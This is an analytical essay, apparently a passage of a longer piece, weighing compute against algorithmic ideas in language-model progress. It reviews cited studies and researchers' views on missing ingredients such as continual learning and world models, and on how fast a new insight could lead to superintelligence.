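Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models. They measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of many subjects, and estimated training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. They then fitted this formula:

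ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here *p* is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title, and the remainder covers whatever is peculiar to one model. By this formula, ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to about 69%. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first year of the data and the last nine months, so shared progress was worth as much as multiplying compute by

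10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5

The best score in the data rose from 30%, by Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 85%, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues divided that gain as follows (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding):

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 |
| Remainder | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one that occurred. Mertens and colleagues concluded that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier.

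Ideas mattered more elsewhere. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold. Within single companies, even after adjusting for release dates, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

### How the choice of models affects the answer

The 7.5-fold gain in efficiency took about 1.6 years, or 3.5-fold a year, so this study didn't find unusually slow progress in methods. Compute dominates the result because it grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and that growth depends heavily on which models one compares. Llama 2 70B was the best early model in the data, but OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. Mertens and colleagues relied on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations for GPT-4.5.

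Earlier figures suggest that the compute in large training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would grow only ninefold over the 19 months between the two models. Given the 7.5-fold gain in efficiency, compute would then account for about half of the progress, measured in logarithms, instead of nearly all of it.

The large negative remainder is another reason for caution. It implies that GPT-4.5, relative to OpenAI's other models, used its compute about 44 times less efficiently than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's. Some of that inefficiency may be real, but the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute could also be much too high. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without such estimates and still found that compute was the largest factor. That finding therefore doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4.5, though the exact share due to compute is much less certain.

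Inefficient models can also make progress in methods look faster than it was at the best laboratories. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* pointed out that some developers make up for poor methods by using a lot of compute, and gave Grok 3 as an example. The next models to match such a system will need far less compute.

### Anthropic's opposite conclusion

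Jared Kaplan led the 2020 study of scaling laws and later became chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He added that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

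The figure of 10^26 operations is an upper limit, so by itself it doesn't show how fast compute grew. If Anthropic's models had used 10^24 operations a few years earlier, for example, compute could still have grown nearly a hundredfold. The word "most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov suggested in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic's largest models had probably used more than that.

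The comparisons between individual models are better evidence. Kaplan compared the models' pretraining losses, which measure how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, with their scores on an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models.

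*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models, including the same four, and 38 tests on a single scale. Its method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, so it can compare models that never took the same test.

| Model | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | 2.09 |
| o1 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
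| o3 | 149 | 2.51 |

OpenAI improved on GPT-4o in two ways. GPT-4.5 was a much larger model without reasoning training, while o1 added reasoning training to a model with almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. On both scales, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about one and a half times GPT-4.5's. This is hard to reconcile with the view that nearly all frontier progress comes from bigger training runs. But reasoning training also uses compute, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of ideas from the effect of compute.

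### Why the two accounts differ

Part of the explanation is that Mertens and colleagues excluded the models in which the new kind of training mattered most. When they put ten reasoning models back, including o1, frontier progress depended less on compute, but compute was still the largest factor. Their data also end in March 2025, while Kaplan was writing about models up to late 2026.

The estimates also depend on the test. When Mertens and colleagues used difficult mathematics problems instead of MMLU-Pro, shared progress was equivalent to using 11 times the compute rather than 7.5 times, and the spread within companies was 186-fold rather than 41-fold. Developers had probably worked especially hard on mathematics. Compute still explained about three-quarters of performance at the frontier.

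It is harder to decide what counts as compute. Both accounts count the operations that produce a finished model, but not the experiments its developers ran to learn how to train it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. So a laboratory may have needed an enormous amount of compute to find an idea that an outside analyst records as a pure gain in efficiency. This helps explain why Kaplan could credit algorithms with most recent progress and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

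Estimates can also understate progress in algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard to keep ever larger groups of faster chips busy. If they succeed, the chips run at the same fraction of their maximum speed as before, and the company trains bigger models. An outsider then records growth in compute but no progress in algorithms, although the growth required many small inventions.

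### Better data as a substitute for ideas

Neither account treats data as a separate category. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that few truly algorithmic changes have had a massive impact in recent years. The main ones were reasoning training and mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning, and both depend heavily on good datasets. Millidge thinks better data has mattered far more than most other changes.

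Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes a similar case by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Epoch AI thinks better data probably explains much of the gap. For example, a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's abilities after learning from its output, with 3% of the compute that had gone into the original. (Somebody still had to train the larger model first, and the calculation leaves that out.)

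Data may also explain a surprising finding by Mertens and colleagues, that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Microsoft's Phi models were trained largely on text that other models had generated for that purpose. A method for producing good training text is an idea, but most of its value may come from thousands of decisions about what to include. That would fit the many-components view better than the view that progress depends on finding one principle.

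### Estimates of the yearly gain

Researchers disagree widely about how fast efficiency improves. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate was about sixfold a year, and Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. Cunningham and colleagues compare several other estimates, including one of 2.5-fold from Gundlach and colleagues, who measured only improvements in pretraining.

These rates imply very different answers to the question of ideas or compute. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year. Its share of the total progress, in logarithms, is then

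ln 4 / (ln 4 + ln(yearly gain in efficiency))

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency a year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 60% |
| Mertens and colleagues, as a yearly rate | 3.5-fold | 53% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 44% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 38% |

Compute and efficiency both matter a lot in all of these estimates. Kaplan's statement suggests that the lower shares are closer to the truth for Anthropic, especially if its compute grew less than fourfold a year. However, "efficiency" includes better data in only some rows of this table. It also partly reflects old ideas, above all the transformer, whose advantage grows in larger training runs.

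### The faster fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained why he considers these losses important. He thinks the many methods in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. This view is close to premise 1, that a few general principles account for most of intelligence, but it leaves little room for premise 2, that one of them is still undiscovered.

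The figures show little improvement in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. That may go too far, because a company can use better pretraining methods to build a cheaper model with the same loss, and the loss figures would not show that improvement.

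Then the loss began to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line that could bend once, and it falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. An unpublished idea could have caused this, but so could more compute or better data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape was partly an artifact of the measurement. Radar Digital reports that measures of ability did not speed up as much. If a new insight caused the faster fall in loss, it had not produced a comparable jump in what the models could do.

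In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that progress had sped up only once at each of two companies, by a factor of about two, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggested that large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted later, could explain both changes. If so, one idea changed the trend at both companies, which supports the importance of large ideas. But others attribute Anthropic's change to AI systems that helped with its research, and the data are too sparse to rule this out.

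### One large idea or many small ones

Suppose a company's efficiency rises tenfold in a year. The cause could be a single tenfold improvement from one idea, or 24 improvements of 10% each, since 1.1^24 is about 9.8. An outsider who knows only the compute and test scores of the finished models could not tell which.

Mertens and colleagues' formula can't distinguish them either. It treats each company's advantage as fixed for the whole period, so if a laboratory makes a discovery halfway through, much of the effect ends up in the variation the formula leaves unexplained, mixed with the effects of tuning and specialization. The 41-fold spread within companies is large enough to include the effect of a very valuable secret, but dozens of minor differences could also produce it.

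A company could estimate how much each improvement contributed by retraining a model many times, leaving out a different one each time. It would also have to test combinations, because improvements often depend on one another, and repeat the experiment at several scales, because some improvements, like the transformer, help more in larger runs. Doing all this for a leading model would be extremely expensive.

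No public dataset contains results of this kind for the leading closed laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending, and how much of the research AI does. Those figures would greatly improve estimates of how much progress came from compute, but a company could publish them all without revealing whether its progress came from one idea or many.

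## Is an ingredient still missing?

Even a complete account of past progress wouldn't show whether AI still lacks a principle. Several prominent researchers defend some form of premise 2, that at least one principle of intelligence is undiscovered, and have named what they think is missing. Only one of them, Steven Byrnes, also clearly predicts a sudden jump.

### A simple core

Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that large language models lack, and that developers work around its absence with huge amounts of compute and engineering. By his standard, a general AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He expects that language models will never do this, whatever further training they get. He guesses, with little confidence, that general AI is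 5 to 25 years away.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. Like Hawkins, he treats it as one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns everything from vision to physics. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and their simulations have no practical use. A correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that could do what people do. Byrnes concludes that an enormously valuable algorithm exists and that researchers haven't found it after decades of work.

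The brain proves that some system can learn as people do, but it is weaker evidence that the system is simple. Byrnes points out that the design has to fit in the genome. However, the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, while the code for training a basic language model takes up far less than one megabyte. Most of the genome has nothing to do with how the brain learns, so the real figure must be much lower, but it still leaves room for a great many separate parts.

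In June 2026 Byrnes compared language models to chess programs, each of which easily beats the last without getting any closer to taking over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things but always stay bad at others that matter. The view is coherent, but almost no list of successes could refute it unless its supporters say in advance what models will stay bad at.

### World models and experience

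Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which is working on an alternative to language models. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He argued that AI needs a world model, which predicts the state of the world after an action. A system with a good world model can plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. LeCun wants such models to learn from video, sound and scientific data.

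In a Paris talk that *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, LeCun also listed consistent memory, planning and reasoning, so he doesn't claim that one idea is enough. If each of these helps on its own, AI should improve as researchers add each one. They would produce a jump only if each were nearly useless without the others, as in the product rule.

Sutton, whose bitter lesson many people cite in favor of scaling, objects that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that events don't surprise a language model in any real sense, because it doesn't change when something unexpected happens. Sutton's alternative is an agent that acts, observes the result and adjusts itself for as long as it exists. The agent has four parts: a policy for choosing actions, a value function that estimates how well things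 are going, a perception system, and a model of what each action leads to.

Sutton considers this design already known, since reinforcement learning has worked this way for decades. He thinks nobody has a good method for making what a system learns in one situation carry over to others. Gradient descent finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but he argues that nothing in it favors solutions that generalize well. When solutions do generalize well, he thinks it is because researchers kept adjusting the system until it worked.

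Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that researchers could always have combined human knowledge with scalable methods, but that in practice they get locked into the human knowledge. This prediction about researchers' habits gives little reason to think the combination can't work. Reasoning training is already a limited version of that combination.

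### Generalizing from little

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, once credited OpenAI's success to its faith in large networks. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expected another age of research to follow, "just with big computers", and didn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

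Sutskever thought the most fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He imagined one student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who practices for 100 hours and also does very well. He thought the second would probably have the better career, and that models resemble the first. This, he thought, might explain why a model can do so well on difficult tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

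He also suggested that people benefit from a better value function, partly in the form of emotions, which lets them recognize early that an approach is failing. But he added that AI could do the same things without a value function, just more slowly. That means a value function would make AI more efficient, while premise 3 requires an ingredient that AI can't do without.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. His test, ARC, consists of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples. GPT-4o scored about 5% on it. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more compute. Reasoning training therefore supplied much of what the test had seemed to show was missing, but at a high cost per puzzle,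 which counts against a system by Chollet's definition. Chollet did not pair the idea of a missing ingredient with a prediction of a jump, and had argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was implausible.

### Learning that lasts

In 2026, people most often name continual learning as the missing ingredient. Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), describes it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but it starts the next one without that knowledge unless an outside system has saved it. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, compares updating a model to having to relearn driving from the beginning to learn parallel parking.

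Patel thinks this limits how much work AI can do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he argued that the models lack abilities they need for broad economic value, and he rejected the idea that companies are merely slow to adopt AI. He expected general AI within a decade or two, in the form of billions of systems that can copy and merge what they have learned.

Byrnes proposed the most precise test in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). Researchers would train a language model on text with linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, removed. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's input and ask it hard questions that go beyond them. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail, but nobody has run the experiment.

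His reason is that a model has only a fixed number of layers in which to build up ideas that depend on one another. While it processes one token, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model must fit all of this into those layers. It can write notes, but Byrnes argues that these only add to the textbook material it must make sense of from the beginning at every token. A human student, by contrast, changes her brain over weeks of study, until sentences that once meant nothing to her become easy.

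A participant replied that when a model writes text, the results of its last layer can return to its first. Reinforcement learning might train a model to write explanations that its early layers can use quickly. The participant also thought AI could automate AI research without learning anything as new to it as linear algebra is to a beginner, because it already knows the relevant fields. Byrnes seems right that a long chain of unfamiliar concepts would be very hard for a fixed network. Experiments would have to show how long a chain it can manage, and long written reasoning has already let models do much more than one would expect from their number of layers.

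Some of the tests below follow from what these people have written, though they didn't propose them.

| Who | Missing ingredient | A test it implies | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | A simple core algorithm like the cortex's | Mastering a subject absent from training by reading about it | A jump, in two years or less |
| LeCun | World models, memory and planning | A robot doing unfamiliar housework | A new approach replaces language models |
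| Sutton | Learning from experience that transfers well | Steady improvement at a new job from its results alone | A more scalable method takes over |
| Sutskever | Human-like generalization | Broad skill after little practice | More research before AI transforms everything |
| Chollet | Efficient acquisition of skills | New puzzles solved as cheaply as people solve them | No intelligence explosion |
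| Patel | Learning on the job | A model that becomes more useful after months at one company | A delay of a decade or two |

### The results of 2026

In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, to answer a common argument from skeptics that if a much better kind of AI existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes replied that the problem was still unsolved even though it had long carried a million-dollar prize, and that its proof might turn out to be elegant. In November 2026, a proof found with AI's help settled the hypothesis.

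The proof supports the first half of his answer, since a valuable result did stay out of reach for 167 years. But AI's part in finding it casts some doubt on his expectation that language models would contribute to the next approach only as helpful tools, like search engines and software libraries.

In the 2026 discussion, Byrnes wrote that language models had not been coming up with useful new conceptual frames in mathematics, despite their impressive results. Solving a famous problem doesn't settle whether he is right, because the proof may introduce new concepts or combine old ones in a way nobody had tried. Still, this limitation is much smaller than what many skeptics of language models once had in mind.

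Scores on exam-style mathematics have also risen faster than expected. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, expected models to reach 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), he reported that they had reached 94% by September, so language models were not near their limit in mathematics when he made that forecast.

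These results are a poor test of Sutton's claim, though. In September 2025, after models had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, he told Patel that mathematics is more like computation or planning, while a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. A system needs new observations to work out a particular client's preferences, but not to work out a proof.

OpenAI's figures on its own research cover tasks closer to ordinary work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents finished, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

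Doubling in seven months is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are minor tools for researchers. But a task of two to four hours barely tests lasting learning, because an agent can keep everything it needs in its input. The low score on serving code fits Byrnes's expectation that models do worst in unusual private codebases full of interconnected details, although such tasks might simply be harder.

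LeCun's claims have held up unevenly. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him calling language models "completely useless, essentially" with real signals such as video and industrial sensor data. He cited the lack of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars. Later in 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, as reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. "Completely useless" was too strong, but a 39% failure rate in simulation is still too high for a domestic robot.

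Sutskever's doubt about scale is still largely untested, although Kaplan's view that better methods have driven most recent progress fits his advice.

The clearest remaining gap between models and people is how much data they need to learn. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 110 million by the age of fifteen. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because children also see and touch things and start with a brain shaped by evolution, while models learn far more facts than any person does. The gap matters little in subjects with plenty of text, but it is a serious limitation in a company whose methods nobody has written down.

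### Work on lasting learning

The easiest substitute for learning is to keep notes. AI agents save summaries and instructions in files and read them later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this will become quite useful in 2026 and 2027 as models get better at it, but says that some models still use notes badly. Kimi K2.5, for instance, kept bringing up a note about apples when it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored it.

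Other researchers want the model itself to change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) describes Titans, a Google design from the end of 2024 with a small memory network that keeps learning while the model is in use. For each piece of input, the memory tries to produce a value from a key, and then corrects itself:

new memory = (1 − forgetting) × old memory − step × gradient of (prediction − value)²

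Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0 and should be 1. With no forgetting and a step size of 0.25, the first correction moves it to 0.5 and the second to 0.75. Surprising input therefore changes the memory a lot, and familiar input hardly changes it. The full version also carries part of each correction over to the next. Ordinary training teaches the model what to store and how fast to forget. After further training for the task, Titans answered over 90% of questions correctly when the relevant facts were scattered through a million tokens of text.

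The same researchers then designed Hope, a network whose parts update at different speeds. Fast parts pick up new information, and slower parts gradually absorb it. In one experiment, they modified an existing language model in this way and had it learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model that learned only from its input lost much of the first language when it learned the second. The modified model, with three speeds of memory, scored nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

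This is real progress on forgetting, but at a small scale. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, and the largest version of Hope that the researchers trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. There is also a practical obstacle, because companies serve many users cheaply by running their requests through the same parameters together, and that stops working if each user's model has learned different things.

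Other groups are trying different approaches. Sakana's Doc-to-LoRA trains a second network to turn a document into a small change to a model's parameters, without the usual slow training. Byrnes doesn't count this as "real" continual learning, by which he means a process that can keep building new concepts on earlier ones. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan presented tests of the idea that a model that first identifies the kind of task can then change only the relevant parameters.

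Several partial solutions to lasting learning exist, and some work better than others. If one of them turns out to be the missing ingredient, researchers will have first found it in a crude form. That would count against premise 4, that the insight works at nearly full strength from the start.

### How little compute a late insight might need

Premise 5 is that hardware and data are already plentiful when the insight arrives. Byrnes holds an extreme version. He guesses that an AI as capable and fast as a person could run on about one gaming graphics chip, and could learn everything from scratch on similar hardware. He expects this training to use a thousandth of the compute that language models needed in 2022, and to take perhaps two weeks. He bases these figures on his views about what the brain computes, which other researchers dispute.

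Training PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. A gaming chip that does 10^14 operations a second could do a thousandth of that in about 290 days, and twenty such chips could do it in about two weeks. The world's fastest supercomputer in 2008 could have done it in a month.

If Byrnes is right, someone could have trained a finished version of the algorithm even during the first debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008. The biggest change since then is in the prospects for an unfinished version, because a developer who can use 10^26 operations can now train a system 40,000 times less efficient than the one Byrnes imagines. Researchers with a crude version of the right idea would probably have seen it fail in 2008 and moved on, but in 2026 they could train it with enough compute to see what it can do.

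Abundant hardware therefore has two opposite effects. An insight that arrives in efficient form can improve further at once by using the spare compute. But abundant hardware also lets an inefficient form become impressive much earlier, so the efficient form is less likely to be the first anyone notices.

### Thirty person-years or many more

Byrnes expects the first effect to dominate. He thinks the new kind of AI will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence, and that this will take between zero and two years. The scenario *AI 2027* estimates that a similar gap would take millions of person-years of work. Byrnes's account does not require recursive self-improvement, though it could shorten the period further.

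He argues that language models became useful quickly because they copy what people have written, but he thinks this also limits them. A brain-like system would have to work out its understanding for itself, as AlphaZero did. That would be very hard, but a system that could do valuable things language models can't would already have overcome the main obstacles. Running more copies, speeding it up and adding simulated neurons would soon make it more capable than people. If its designers got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

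Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave the best reply in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects weaker versions of the new method to come first, probably on large clusters and in combination with language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also argues that a simple core doesn't imply quick development, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they took years to build.

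Greenblatt used Go to estimate how much compute it takes to pass through the human range. Suppose a skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 above it. By his reading, AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, so closing the gap of 5.5 would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much. For AI that is matching the best people, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, which gives

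10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times as much compute

This is close to the 40,000-fold surplus that Byrnes's figures imply. If the first impressive version is as efficient as Byrnes expects, existing hardware could take it from skilled to strongly superhuman almost immediately, even at Greenblatt's slower rate. If the first version already needs a leading company's whole budget, the same improvement would take over seven years with compute growing fourfold a year, or less if the algorithm also improves. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how efficient the method is when people first notice it.

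Byrnes has some evidence that algorithms get close to their best efficiency early. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he also wrote, he compared the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019 with the $73 it cost to match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks seven years later. That is about a 600-fold saving, and he suggests this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better-optimized software) × 8 (better data) = 600

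He thinks a brain-like method wouldn't rely on huge datasets, so only the middle two factors would apply, and they come to about 12. These factors are a rough guess, and they start in 2019, two years after transformers were introduced and five years after attention was. They leave out the disputed period, when the main idea was taking shape.

The two also disagreed about whether developers could combine the new method with imitation. Byrnes imagined a woman whose brain had a module that made her repeat whatever she heard others say, and thought it would hinder her learning. Greenblatt answered that language models do more than repeat, since training on random code makes them better at many other things. Developers only need to find some way of using human data, and he expected them to try because it would bring earlier returns. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger, since the first AlphaGo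 started from human games and companies have readily mixed attention with recurrent layers.

Another commenter argued that evolution built the brain through small, useful steps, so the brain's algorithm can't be useless until it is complete. A reply compared AI researchers to someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the engine through many cruder machines that worked, but the copy may do nothing until the last piece is in place. This reply leaves room for a jump only if researchers copy the brain closely. If they build something that only resembles it, they will probably make cruder working versions first.

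### Found sooner and absorbed?

Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), argues that even a missing paradigm needn't delay general AI for long. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for things with no known lifespan. If the field has gone *T* years without a new paradigm, the chance that one arrives within the next *t* years is

*t* / (*T* + *t*)

The transformer appeared nine years earlier, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years.

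This argument is useful against certainty that a new paradigm is decades off, but it is weak evidence for any particular date. It assumes that nothing else is known about how hard the next idea is, and that the next idea will be the one general AI needs. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* drew the opposite conclusion from the fact that neuroscience, despite its age, still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm.

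Alexander also expects no great jump from the new paradigm. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the hardware for that now exists. As long as language models keep improving, companies have little reason to risk their budgets on something else. If progress stops, he expects that companies will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and that progress will then resume where it left off, at about the same rate.

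The first half of this is plausible, but the rate need not be the same. If a new method goes unused until language models stall, there may by then be far more compute available than it needs, and it may improve much faster than they did. Forethought likewise treats the influence of algorithms that help more at larger scale as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the size of future progress.

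Investors are already funding alternatives, before any such stall. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University, and Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). These alternatives are therefore less neglected than Go programs were before DeepMind, which supports Christiano's expectation that crude versions will appear early. But LeCun says companies have staked hundreds of billions on language models, so Yudkowsky could fairly reply that most of the money is on one approach.

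Automated research should speed up the discovery if AI agents can test ideas that nobody has had time to try. They may be less helpful in coming up with the missing idea. Byrnes cites reports that language models fall back on familiar concepts when a project becomes really new, and a missing principle would be extremely unfamiliar.

But once someone has a crude version, the remaining work is largely experiments and engineering, which agents can increasingly do. Suppose the first version is 10,000 times less efficient than the best one, and efficiency doubles every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. Reaching the best version would then take about nine years, or thirteen months if automated researchers work eight times as fast. People outside the field might well see those thirteen months of gradual progress as a jump.

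Faster research also changes what counts as a discontinuity, because AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a sudden gain of 28 points would have equaled nearly five years of progress. Reasoning models gain 14 points a year, so the same jump now equals two years.
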